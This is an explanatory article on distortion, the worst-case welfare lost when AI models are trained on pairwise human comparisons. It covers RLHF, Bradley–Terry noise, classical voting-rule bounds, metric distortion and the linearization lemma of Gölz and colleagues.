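# How much welfare is lost when AI systems are trained on human comparisons: distortion bounds

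## What is distortion, and what does it measure in training on human comparisons?

Distortion measures how much welfare a group can lose when a decision is based only on which options its members prefer, not on how strongly they prefer them. The idea comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other collective decisions, and since 2025 researchers have applied it to the training of AI models. Developers of language models collect human judgments about which of two responses is better, and adjust the model to produce more of what people chose. These judgments are called ordinal feedback because they rank the responses without recording how much better one is than the other. Someone who slightly prefers one answer and someone who finds the other answer useless each contribute one choice. Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best average benefit a model could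 have given its users and the average benefit it gives them after training on their choices. A method with a distortion of 1 loses no welfare, while a distortion of 5 means that for some group of users, the method delivers only about a fifth of the average benefit that was possible.

### How models learn from comparisons

Most of the theory refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, which established this recipe. The team hired about 40 contractors as labelers. For each prompt (the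 text a user submits), a labeler ranked between four and nine responses sampled from the team's models. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, and the data covered about 33,000 prompts.

The reward model is a second neural network, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number r. For each comparison, training imposes the penalty

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

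Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The penalty is close to zero when the winner's score is well above the loser's, and it grows as the winner's score falls toward and then below the loser's. The penalty depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

In the last step, the language model generates responses to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model's probabilities toward high-scoring responses. The scores are a proxy for what people want, and a model optimized too strongly for them produces responses that score well without being good. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the model this step started with, which is called the reference policy and written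 π_ref. For a fixed prompt, a policy is the probability distribution over a model's responses.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective as RLHF but trains directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) drops the single score and looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average in pairwise comparisons. Distortion concerns training on human comparisons, which is one part of how developers now train a model after pretraining. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and says it mainly teaches style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

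### One score for people who disagree

Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Labelers with identical tastes would agree at about that rate if each picked the better response 84% of the time. So would labelers who never make a mistake but whose preferences split 84 to 16 on every pair. The usual reward model corresponds to the first case. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write that the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth.

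If users really disagree, fitting one set of scores to everyone also aggregates their preferences, as a voting rule does, because the fitted scores determine whose wishes prevail on each pair. Suppose x beats y in 60% of comparisons. The best-fitting scores then differ by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, whether every user picks x 60% of the time or 60% of users always pick x and the rest always pick y. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as a reward model for a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain the pooled data. They ask whether a model that suits this user also serves the real users well on average.

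### The same votes, different welfare

In the distortion framework, each user has a utility u(x), a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much response x is worth to them. The training data never include these numbers. The average utility of a response, AvgUtil(x), is the mean of u(x) over the population, and the average utility of a policy is the mean of AvgUtil(x) over the responses it produces. Averaging assumes that different people's utilities are on a common scale, which is open to dispute.

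Suppose 100 users choose between two responses, A and B. 51 users value A at 0.1 and B at 0, while the other 49 value B at 1 and A at 0. If everyone votes for the response they prefer, A wins by 51 to 49. But A's average utility is only 0.51 × 0.1 = 0.051, while B's is 0.49, about 9.6 times as high.

It would be tempting to conclude that the rule should have chosen B. But the votes give no ground for that, because another population casts exactly the same ones:

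| Population | The 51 who prefer A | The 49 who prefer B | Average utility of A | Average utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild majority | A = 0.1, B = 0 | A = 0, B = 1 | 0.051 | 0.49 |
| Strong majority | A = 1, B = 0 | A = 0, B = 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.049 |

With the strong majority, A is the right choice, and a rule that picked B would lose by a factor of about 10.4. Both populations produce the same tally, so any rule that receives only the tally and names a single winner does badly on one of them. Tossing a coin between A and B loses a factor of about 1.8 on either population, which is why randomization matters in this literature. If the mild majority valued A at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the votes would stay the same, but the loss from choosing A would rise to a factor of about 96.

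### Noisy choices

People do not vote this mechanically. Someone who barely prefers A will sometimes pick B, and someone who cares a great deal seldom will. The standard description of this is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a user picks x over y with probability

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))).

The parameter β sets how reliably choices follow utilities. At β = 5, a user whose utilities differ by 0.1 picks the preferred response 62% of the time, and a user whose utilities differ by 1 does so 99% of the time. At β = 50, the user with the 0.1 difference also picks the preferred response 99% of the time. As β grows without limit, everyone votes as in the table.

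RLHF trains its reward model by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to the whole population. Gölz and colleagues assume that each user follows a separate Bradley–Terry model, based on that user's utilities, and study what happens when RLHF fits a single one to the mixture.

Noise of this kind helps because it makes the comparisons partly reflect how strongly people prefer a response. A's win rate is the share of the population's choices between A and B that go to A. At β = 5, it is about 32% with the mild majority and 69% with the strong one, so picking the response with the higher win rate selects the better one in both cases. At β = 50, the win rates are 50.7% and 51.3%, so A wins in both cases, and welfare with the mild majority is again lower by a factor of 9.6.

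More data of the same kind cannot always solve this problem. Halpern and colleagues point out that when choice probabilities do not rise linearly with the utility gap, as with the logistic curve, two populations can produce identical win rates but differ in average utility, even with only two responses.

(The symbols vary between works. Gölz and colleagues call β a temperature, though a higher value means less randomness, and Halpern and colleagues write η for it. In Lambert's book, and in the InstructGPT work, β is something unrelated: the weight of the penalty for leaving the reference policy.)

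### The KL limit and the formula

That penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(x) · log(π(x)/π_ref(x)), summed over all responses x.

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies are the same. If the reference policy produces A and B half the time each, moving all the probability to A gives a divergence of log 2, about 0.69. If the reference policy produces A only once in a thousand times, the same move gives log 1000, about 6.9. Promoting a response that the reference policy rarely produces therefore requires a large divergence, however much users would like that response.

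In practice developers subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward. Gölz and colleagues work with a KL limit, a cap τ that the divergence may not exceed, and prove the two versions equivalent in the sense that any policy one of them returns is also optimal for the other at a suitable setting. The cap makes for a fair comparison, since it fixes the set of policies among which a method may choose. For a training method f, they define

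dist(f) = sup [ max AvgUtil(π) / AvgUtil(f) ].

The maximum in the numerator runs over all policies π within the KL limit. The denominator is the average utility of the policy that f produces from the comparisons. The supremum, "sup", is the least upper bound of the ratio over all populations of users, reference policies and KL limits. The noise level β stays fixed, so the theorems give distortion as a function of β.

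"Worst-case" refers only to that supremum. Users are a random sample and their choices are noisy, but the definition averages over this randomness and then lets the number of comparisons grow without bound, so an unlucky batch of data does not affect the result. Distortion therefore measures the loss on the least favourable population when data are unlimited, and a method with high distortion may still do well on most populations. One bad case is enough to prove that a method's distortion is at least some number, whereas an upper bound has to hold for every population.

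The numerator is the welfare from the best single distribution over responses for everyone, which *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) calls the "best fixed lottery". This benchmark is subject to the same KL limit as the method, so distortion excludes any welfare lost to the limit itself. With the mild majority and no KL limit, the benchmark is 0.49, while giving every user their own favourite would achieve 0.541. Distortion also excludes this gap, because it comes from serving everyone the same thing and not from ignorance of their utilities.

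### Where the idea comes from

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006, for voting among cooperating software agents. Caragiannis and Procaccia explain why such agents might vote. Choosing the option with the highest total utility requires every agent to report its full utility function, which may be infeasible where communication is restricted. A vote requires less communication but may elect an option with lower total utility. For human voters, the obstacle is more often mental effort. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues observe in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) that people can rank options far more easily than they can put numbers on them, and the case for collecting comparisons in RLHF is much the same.

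Their survey opens with an example similar to the one above. Half the voters prefer a and half prefer b, but the supporters of a are nearly indifferent, with a utility of about 1/2 for each option, while the supporters of b have utility 1 for b and 0 for a. Electing a then yields a third of the welfare that b would. The loss is smaller than the earlier 9.6 partly because each voter's utilities add up to 1, so no voter can have low utility for both options. Even under such assumptions, classical results show that some well-regarded voting rules have unbounded distortion, as Alipour and Goyal (2026) note in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*.

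In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) called for applying distortion to preference training and explained why it would not transfer directly. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and the classical theory assumes that each voter ranks all of them without error. In RLHF the possible responses are endless, each labeler compares only a few, and the choices are noisy. One of their examples is a labeler who likes both longer answers and answers free of gender stereotypes, but cares much more about avoiding stereotypes. They suggested averaging over the noise in people's votes while taking the worst case over the hidden preferences that could explain them.

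Gölz and colleagues define distortion this way and say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to define and analyse the distortion of alignment methods systematically. They make the problem tractable by fixing a single prompt with a finite number m of candidate responses and drawing the pairs for comparison from a fixed sampling distribution μ. Considering only one prompt excludes the errors a reward model may make when generalizing from the prompts in its data to new ones. Those errors are separate from distortion and would come on top of it.

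## How much welfare is lost when a rule sees only exact rankings?

The classical work on distortion assumes that every voter ranks all m responses without mistakes. (Voting theorists call the responses candidates or alternatives.) This corresponds to infinite β in the Bradley–Terry model. How much welfare a voting rule can then lose depends on the assumptions about voters' utilities and on whether the rule may pick its winner by lottery.

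### Why utilities need a common scale

In the earlier example of a mild majority, the loss from choosing A grows without limit as A's value to its supporters approaches zero. The same is true of B if its value to its own supporters approaches zero instead. A deterministic rule, which always names a single winner, therefore has unbounded distortion if utilities can take any values.

Lotteries help only a little. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal social choice functions*, consider an election where each of the m responses is some voter's favourite. Any lottery gives at least one response a probability of 1/m or less. If one voter who ranks that response first values it enormously, and nobody else cares much about any response, the lottery delivers about 1/m of the available welfare. Yet a lottery that ignores the votes and gives every response the same chance also loses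 at most a factor of m. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, conclude that without further assumptions, rankings carry no significant information about total welfare.

Rankings don't show how much weight each voter should have. If one voter's utilities all became 100 times larger, that voter's ranking would stay the same, as Shah (2026) points out in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*. Theorists therefore fix the weights by assumption. Under unit-sum utilities, each voter's utilities for the m responses add up to 1. Under unit-range utilities, each voter's favourite response is worth 1 and every other response is worth between 0 and 1. Boutilier and colleagues liken the unit-sum assumption to giving all voters the same number of points to distribute.

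Normalizing each voter's utilities to sum to 1 is a strong assumption. With ten responses, someone who is equally delighted by all of them and someone who finds them all useless both get a utility of 0.1 for each. Normalization preserves only how strongly a voter prefers some responses to others, relative to that voter's own total.

### Plurality and Borda

Plurality elects the response that the most voters rank first. Under unit-sum utilities its distortion is at most m², a result that Anshelevich and colleagues credit to Caragiannis and Procaccia and prove in a few lines. With n voters and m responses, the winner must have at least n/m first places. Each voter who ranks it first values it at 1/m or more, because that voter's utilities add up to 1 and none of the other m − 1 responses is worth more. The winner's average utility is therefore at least 1/m × 1/m = 1/m². No response can have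 an average utility above 1, so the ratio is at most m². (With unit-range utilities every first place is worth 1, and the same argument gives a bound of m.)

Under unit-sum utilities, no deterministic rule can improve on plurality's worst-case loss by more than a constant factor. *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Voudouris, 2025) shows this with an election that, for 11 responses, has ten equal groups of voters. Each group has a different favourite, and everyone ranks the eleventh response, o, second. If a rule elects o, voters may value only their favourites, leaving o worth nothing to anyone. If the rule elects one group's favourite, that group may value all 11 responses equally, at 1/11 each, while everyone else values their top two at 1/2 each. The winner's average utility is then 0.1 × 1/11, or about 0.009, while o's is about 0.459, some 50 times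 as high. With m responses and m − 1 groups, the factor is 1 + m(m − 2)/2.

The Borda count uses more of each ranking. It gives a response m − 1 points for every first place, m − 2 for every second place, and so on down to 0 for last, and elects the response with the most points. Suppose one voter ranks four responses a, b, c, d and another ranks them d, b, c, a. Response b wins with 4 points, ahead of a and d with 3 each and c with 2. But if each voter values their favourite at 1 and everything else at 0, b has an average utility of 0, while a and d each average 0.5. Both normalizations permit these utilities, so the distortion is infinite. Anshelevich and colleagues credit *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2006) with the finding that Borda's distortion is unbounded.

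Borda's choice of b is sensible, though. If each voter values their top two responses at 0.5 each, b has an average utility of 0.5, compared with 0.25 each for a and d. Borda fails the worst-case test because b might be worth nothing, whereas electing a on these ballots loses at most a factor of 5 under unit-sum utilities.

Average-case results are very different from worst-case ones. Boutilier and colleagues prove that if every voter's utility for every response is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, then no rule achieves higher expected welfare than Borda. A voter's k-th choice among m responses then has expected utility (m + 1 − k)/(m + 1), so the expected utilities are evenly spaced, like Borda's points. *Low-Distortion Social Welfare Functions* also reports computer tests in which Borda typically came close to the highest possible welfare.

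### Choosing by lottery

A language model can give different responses to the same prompt, so a lottery is a natural outcome in AI training. In the classical theory, lotteries reduce the loss from order m² to order √m.

Boutilier and colleagues show that no lottery can do better than that order. Suppose there are 100 responses and ten equal groups of voters, each with a different favourite. Any lottery a rule chooses gives at least one group's favourite, x, a probability of 10% or less. Suppose x's group values x at 1 and everything else at 0, while all other voters value every response at 0.01. The average utility of x is then 0.109, and that of every other response is 0.009. The lottery achieves at most 0.1 × 0.109 + 0.9 × 0.009 = 0.019, so choosing x would give at least 5.7 times as much utility. With √m groups, the same argument shows that every rule has a distortion of at least √m/3.

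They also designed a simple rule that comes close to this limit. Each response gets 1 point for every first place, 1/2 for every second place, 1/3 for every third, and so on, and the total is its harmonic score. The rule then uses a fair coin flip to choose between picking a response uniformly at random and picking one with probability proportional to its score.

The scores work because they limit how valuable a response can be. If a voter ranks a response k-th, then k responses, including this one, are worth at least as much to that voter as this one is. Their values add up to at most 1, so this one is worth at most 1/k. If the best response has a high score, the second lottery picks it fairly often. If its score is low, its average utility must also be low, so the uniform lottery, which always achieves an average utility of 1/m, isn't far behind. The resulting bound is 2√(m(ln m + 1)),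 or about 47 for 100 responses. Boutilier and colleagues reduced the bound to the order of √m · log* m with a much more intricate rule. Here log* m is the number of times one must take the logarithm of m to reach 1 or less, which is at most 5 for any m that could matter in practice.

Ebadian and colleagues removed this last factor with their stable lottery rule. It too follows the uniform lottery half the time. The other half of the time, it draws a committee of √m responses and picks one member at random. It draws the committee from a distribution chosen so that, for any response x, the expected share of voters who prefer x to every committee member is below 1/√m. An argument from game theory shows that such a distribution always exists. The argument uses the fact that if x and the committee members are all drawn from the same distribution, each of the √m + 1 draws is equally likely to be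 a given voter's favourite, so x beats the whole committee with a probability of at most 1/(√m + 1).

To show that this rule is good enough, let x be the best response and V its average utility. Most voters like some committee member at least as much as x, and each of the others loses at most 1, so the members' average utilities add up to at least V − 1/√m in expectation. A random member therefore achieves at least V/√m − 1/m, and the uniform lottery achieves at least 1/m. Averaging the two gives at least V/(2√m), so the distortion is at most 2√m.

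With 100 responses, the stable lottery rule loses at most a factor of 20, while every deterministic rule can lose a factor of 4,901 or more. The stable lottery rule has the same guarantee for unit-range utilities, where the best earlier bound was of order m^(2/3). Ebadian and colleagues show that √m is the smallest possible order there too. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) describes the question as settled, apart from the exact constants.

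### When costs are distances

Another line of research, which began with *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences* (Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl, 2015), gets much smaller bounds by assuming more about people. It treats voters and responses as points in a space, where the distance from a voter to a response measures how bad that response is for the voter. Voters rank nearer responses higher, and the rule sees the rankings but not the distances. The rule's metric distortion is the worst-case ratio of the voters' average distance from the response it chooses to the lowest average distance for any response.

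The loss stays small because distances must obey the triangle inequality: going directly from one point to another is never longer than going by way of a third. Suppose that 51% of voters prefer A and 49% prefer B, as in the mild-majority example, and that A and B are a distance D apart. Every supporter of A must be at least D/2 away from B, since anyone closer to B than that would prefer B. The average distance from voters to B is therefore at least 0.51 × D/2 = 0.255D. A's supporters are no farther from A than from B, and B's supporters are at most D farther from A than from B. The average distance to A thus exceeds the average distance to B by at most 0.49D, and the ratio of the two is at most 1 + 0.49/0.255, or about 2.9. Because D limits what is at stake for every voter, a large majority that barely cares can no longer outvote a minority with enormous stakes.

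If the vote splits evenly, the bound rises to 3, and Shah gives an example that reaches it. One voter is at a, and the other is halfway between a and b, so the average distance to b is three times the average distance to a. Moving the first voter to the halfway point and the second to b reverses the distances without changing the votes. Whichever option a deterministic rule picks, it could therefore be worse than the other by a factor of 3. Choosing by coin toss lowers the factor to 2 on average.

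With more than two responses, it is harder to find a rule that never does worse than 3. The 2015 paper proved a distortion of 2m − 1 for plurality and Borda, and of 5 for Copeland's rule, which elects the response that wins the most majority votes against the others. The authors conjectured that a rule called Ranked Pairs would achieve 3, but Goel, Krishnaswamy and Munagala (2017), in *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules*, constructed elections in which its loss approaches 5. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah found a rule with a distortion of 3 in 2020. Plurality Veto, a simpler rule with the same distortion, followed in 2022. It starts by giving each response one point for each voter who ranks it first. The voters then take turns removing a point from the response they like least among those that still have points, and the last response with points left wins.

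The best possible distortion for lotteries is still unknown, but researchers have nearly found it this year. Letting a random voter choose has a distortion just below 3, and the two-voter example shows that no rule can guarantee less than 2. Charikar and Ramakrishnan raised this lower bound to 2.11264 in 2022. Charikar and others brought the upper bound down to 2.753 in 2024. Frank, in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (2026), and Ye independently lowered it to 2.5, and Shah then lowered it to 2.1441. The best upper bound so far is 2.1248, from Cai, Frank and colleagues in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026). Shah's rule and this one both rely on stable lotteries, as does the rule of Ebadian and colleagues. Shah obtained his proofs with GPT-5.6 Sol and checked them himself, and Cai and colleagues say that the main ideas of their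 analysis came from that model and GPT-6 Astra.

These bounds require full rankings, which developers of language models do not collect. Goel and colleagues proved that a rule that sees only the win rate of each pair of responses cannot have a metric distortion below 3, even if it randomizes. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) lists the best results for different kinds of information:

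| What a randomized rule sees | Smallest possible metric distortion |
|---|---|
| Every voter's full ranking | between 2.11264 and 2.1248 |
| How often voters give each ranking of any three responses | 7/3, about 2.33 |
| The win rate for each pair | 3 |
| Only which response wins each pair | 4 |

Maximal lotteries, the kind of distribution that NLHF is designed to find, achieve the distortion of 3 in the third row. A rule that sees full rankings can get below 3 without randomizing widely. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that improves on 3 by a small, unspecified amount. The rule draws with equal chance from a shortlist whose length doesn't depend on m.

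Metric distortion is a ratio of average costs and utilitarian distortion is a ratio of average utilities, so a distortion of 3 means something different in each case. If utility is 1 minus cost, two responses with average costs of 0.1 and 0.3 have average utilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and choosing the worse one reduces average utility by a factor of about 1.3. With costs of 0.3 and 0.9, the cost ratio is still 3, but the utilities are 0.7 and 0.1, and choosing the worse one reduces average utility by a factor of 7.

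The triangle inequality also implies that if two users both love one response, they have similar costs for every other response. Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah (2023), in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds*, doubt that this always holds even in the standard examples. People choosing where to build a public facility may care whether it is on their way to work as well as how far away it is, and voters may trust one politician more than another whose positions are just as close to their own. Cai, Frank and colleagues defend the framework because a rule with low metric distortion must do well in every space that fits the rankings. They take this as evidence that the rule behaves reasonably, whether or not any one space describes the voters.

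### Both guarantees at once

Someone who is unsure whether costs behave like distances would want a rule with a good guarantee either way. Gkatzelis and colleagues found that no existing rule had the best guarantee under both assumptions. The table combines their comparison with the Borda results above; "constant" means that the bound does not grow with the number of responses.

| Rule | Metric distortion | Distortion with unit-sum utilities |
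|---|---|---|
| Plurality | order m | order m² |
| Borda | 2m − 1 | unbounded |
| Copeland | 5 | unbounded |
| Plurality Veto | 3 | grows with the number of voters |
| Pruned Plurality Veto | constant | order m² |
| Random voter's favourite | just below 3 | order m√m |
| Stable lottery rule | unbounded | order √m |
| Truncated Harmonic rule | constant | order √m, up to a logarithmic factor |

The conflicts come from how each rule chooses a winner. Plurality Veto can elect a compromise that nearly everyone ranks second and hardly anyone ranks first. With unit-sum utilities, such a response may have almost no value, as in the Borda example. The stable lottery rule gives every response some chance of winning. If all voters are located exactly at a, its cost is zero, so even a tiny chance of a distant response winning makes the cost ratio infinite.

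Gkatzelis and colleagues resolve both conflicts by modifying existing rules. Pruned Plurality Veto is a deterministic variant of Plurality Veto, and the Truncated Harmonic rule is a variant of the lottery that Boutilier and colleagues built from harmonic scores. Each matches the best possible order under both assumptions, except for the logarithmic factor in the table. This result depends on complete rankings. If voters name only their favourite, any lottery with constant metric distortion has distortion of at least order m^1.5 under unit-sum utilities. Without the metric requirement, a lottery can achieve order m.

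### Why the results fit AI training poorly

Bounds that grow with the number of options, m, are informative when m is small. *Low-Distortion Social Welfare Functions* reports that 98.3% of polls on RoboVote, a website that helps groups make decisions, had ten or fewer options. For ten options, the stable lottery rule guarantees a factor of about 6. For a language model, m is far larger. Even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10^60 possible sequences of 20 words, and the square root of that is 10^30. A bound that large is uninformative, and because the lower bounds grow at the same rate, no other rule can fix this within the framework. The rules themselves are also poorly suited to language models. The stable lottery rule, for example, would have a model produce random text half the time. Ebadian and colleagues note that a much smaller fraction would do, but the constant in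 the bound then gets worse.

Metric distortion avoids the growth with m, and its bound of 3 for pairwise win rates suits the data developers collect. But it avoids that growth by limiting how much users' stakes can differ, and the mild majority's votes were misleading because the stakes differed so much.

The classical bounds also favour the wrong rules. Alipour and Goyal observe that plurality has the best possible order of distortion among deterministic rules under unit-sum utilities, even though it discards most of each ranking and suffers from the spoiler effect. A spoiler is an option that cannot win but takes first places from a similar one, which then loses. This happens occasionally with short lists of candidates, but almost any response from a language model has countless paraphrases, so first places would be spread so thinly that hardly any response had more than one. Plurality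 also requires each person's favourite among all m responses, which no practical number of pairwise comparisons can reveal. Copeland and Borda, which Alipour and Goyal regard as better rules on principle, have unbounded distortion. Alipour and Goyal show that this conflict between the bounds and their judgment disappears once voters choose with some randomness, as real labelers do.

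## How much loss is unavoidable when people's comparisons are noisy?

The classical bounds are large because exact rankings do not show how strongly people prefer one response to another. Noisy choices partly show this, as in the example of mild and strong majorities at β = 5.

If a developer could show one user the same two responses thousands of times and get a fresh answer each time, the win rate would reveal how strongly the user prefers one to the other. At β = 5, a user who picks x 62% of the time must value it about 0.1 more than y. Gölz and colleagues point out that enough such data would reveal all of a user's utilities, apart from a constant added to all of them, and so identify the best response for that user. But preference data pool the choices of many users, and each user may contribute only one. The pooled win rates still reflect strength of preference, but less precisely.

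Noise helps only if people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In the Mallows model, another standard model of noisy rankings, a voter reverses each pair with a fixed probability below 1/2, however strong the preference. If voters in the mild-majority example reversed their choice 10% of the time, A would still win, by 50.8% to 49.2% instead of 51% to 49%. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Goyal and Sarmasarkar, 2024) excludes this model because its error probabilities don't depend on how much closer one option is to the voter than another.

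Developers can also throw the information away. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent AI developers take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the winner. A response that wins 51% of the choices then gets the same label as one that wins 95%.

### Votes in proportion to utility

In one simple model, noise eliminates the welfare loss. Caragiannis and Procaccia (2011), in *Voting almost maximizes social welfare despite limited communication*, considered software agents that use a fixed procedure to turn their utilities into a vote. Suppose each agent's utilities add up to 1, and the agent votes for one option, picking each with probability equal to its utility. An option worth 0.3 to an agent then receives 0.3 votes from that agent on average, so the option's expected number of votes across all agents equals its total utility.

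In the earlier example, half the voters are nearly indifferent between a and b, valuing each at about 1/2, while the other half value b at 1 and a at 0. Exact votes produce a tie, but with proportional votes the indifferent half splits evenly and b wins by three to one, which is also the ratio of the two average utilities. Chance variation in the count averages out as the number of voters grows. Caragiannis and Procaccia found that randomized votes can achieve very low distortion, especially when voters far outnumber options.

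The same reasoning would work for pairwise comparisons if the probability of choosing x rose linearly with the utility gap. Suppose each user picked x over y with probability 1/2 + (u(x) − u(y))/2. Averaged over users, the win rate of x would be 1/2 + (AvgUtil(x) − AvgUtil(y))/2. With enough data, the response with the highest average utility would win a majority of its comparisons with each alternative, and a rule that picked it would have a distortion of 1.

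The logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model flattens as the utility gap between two responses grows. At β = 5, a gap of 0.1 raises the probability of choosing the preferred response by 0.122 above one half. A gap of 1, ten times as large, raises it by only 0.493, about four times as much. Someone with a very strong preference already picks the same response almost every time, so an even stronger preference would barely change their choices. Weak preferences therefore count for more per unit of utility than strong ones.

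The logistic curve can arise from users misjudging each response by a random amount and picking the one that seems better. Alipour and Goyal explain that the errors must follow a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, with scale 1/β. At β = 5, each error has a standard deviation of about 0.26 on the scale from 0 to 1. The analysis is much the same whether these are mistakes or passing moods that affect what a user really wants. If the errors have mean zero, they average out over a large population, so each response's average utility is the same with or without them.

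### The linearization lemma

Two straight lines are enough to bound the logistic curve. Gölz and colleagues use them to derive what they call the linearization lemma, on which most of their results depend. Here p(x ≻ y) is the win rate of x against y, and a single user's utility gap, d = u(x) − u(y), lies between −1 and 1.

If d is positive or zero, the curve bends downward, so it lies below its tangent at zero:

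σ(βd) − 1/2 ≤ βL·d, where L = σ′(0) = 1/4.

If d is negative, the curve bends upward, so it lies below the straight line that joins its values at −1 and 0:

σ(βd) − 1/2 ≤ βℓ_β·d, where ℓ_β = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

The tangent is the steeper of the two lines, so L is at least as large as ℓ_β. Because utilities are never negative, a single inequality covers both cases:

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))) − 1/2 ≤ β(L·u(x) − ℓ_β·u(y)).

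For positive d, this replaces L with the smaller ℓ_β in front of u(y), which can only increase the right-hand side. For negative d, it replaces ℓ_β with the larger L in front of u(x), which does the same. The right-hand side is now linear in the two utilities, so averaging it over all users gives an upper bound on the win rate. Swapping x and y gives a lower bound:

β(ℓ_β·AvgUtil(x) − L·AvgUtil(y)) ≤ p(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ β(L·AvgUtil(x) − ℓ_β·AvgUtil(y)).

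The individual utilities have dropped out. Whatever the population looks like, two averages are enough to limit the win rate.

In the mild-majority example at β = 5, A has an average utility of 0.051 and B has 0.49. The lemma's upper bound on A's win rate is 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.051 − 0.493 × 0.49, or 32.2%, and the actual rate is 32.1%. The two are close because this population resembles the worst case, in which people who prefer A barely care and people who prefer B care as much as possible. At β = 50, the bound rises to 89%, so it no longer rules out a win for A, the worse response.

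If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the upper bound cannot be negative, so AvgUtil(y) is at most L/ℓ_β times AvgUtil(x). With two responses, choosing the one with the higher win rate therefore loses at most a factor of L/ℓ_β. Maximal lotteries extend this guarantee to any number of responses. At β = 5, the factor is 2.53, whereas with exact votes the loss has no limit.

The lemma requires only that utilities lie between 0 and 1, which Gölz and colleagues note is weaker than the unit-sum and unit-range normalizations. Noise partly replaces those normalizations, because users who care little about the choice answer almost at random and their votes largely cancel out. This depends on β being the same for everyone, because otherwise a careless user with strong preferences would make the same choices as an attentive user with weak ones.

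### The unavoidable factor

Gölz and colleagues also prove that, in the setting where each user makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a smaller loss than this factor once the number of responses is large. Written out in full, it is

L/ℓ_β = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

The table gives its value alongside how often users pick the response they prefer.

| β | Preferred response chosen, gap of 0.1 | Preferred response chosen, gap of 1 | Unavoidable factor |
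|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 55% | 88% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 62% | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 73% | 99.995% | 5.00 |
| 50 | 99.3% | almost always | 25.00 |

The factor measures how far the logistic curve departs from a straight line over the range of possible utility gaps. When β is small, the curve is nearly straight over this range, and the factor is roughly 1 + β²/12, which approaches 1 as β shrinks. When β is large, the curve is nearly flat over most of the range, and the factor grows like β/2. As β goes to infinity, choices become exact and the loss has no bound, as in the classical theory without normalization.

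The noisiest choices give the best guarantee because distortion is measured as if data were unlimited. At β = 0.1, a gap of 0.1 in average utility moves the win rate only from 50% to about 50.25%, and it takes some 40,000 comparisons of that one pair to bring the standard error down to the size of the effect. A developer with a finite labeling budget would not want users to choose that randomly.

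Unlike the classical bounds, the factor does not grow with the number of responses m, so it is still informative for language models. Gölz and colleagues give the example of users who pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time. In that case, β is about 4.60 and the factor is 2.34.

### A population whose votes reveal nothing

To prove that the loss is unavoidable, Gölz and colleagues construct a population whose comparisons contain no information about which response is best. At β = 5, it can look like this:

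| Users | Share | Utility of a | Utility of every other response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devoted minority | 2.47% | 1 | 0 |
| Mild majority | 97.53% | 0 | 0.01 |

The average utility of a is 0.0247, and that of every other response is 0.0098, so a is worth about 2.5 times as much. But when users compare a with another response b, the two groups' preferences cancel out, and a wins exactly 50% of the time. The minority picks a 99.3% of the time, which raises its win rate by 0.0247 × 0.493, or 0.0122. The majority picks a 48.75% of the time, which lowers its win rate by 0.9753 × 0.0125, also 0.0122. Any two other responses also split evenly, because every user is indifferent between them.

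The data are therefore all fair coin flips, and they would look the same if any other response took the place of a. Any rule must give at least one of the m responses a probability of 1/m or less. If that response is the valuable one, the rule achieves little more than 0.0098. The loss is at least a factor of about 2.2 with 10 responses and about 2.5 with 100. The ratio rises to the full 2.534 as the majority's utility falls from 0.01 toward zero and the minority shrinks to match.

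Picking one of m responses at random limits the loss to a factor of m, even when β is very high, so the bound of β/2 applies only when m is much larger than β/2.

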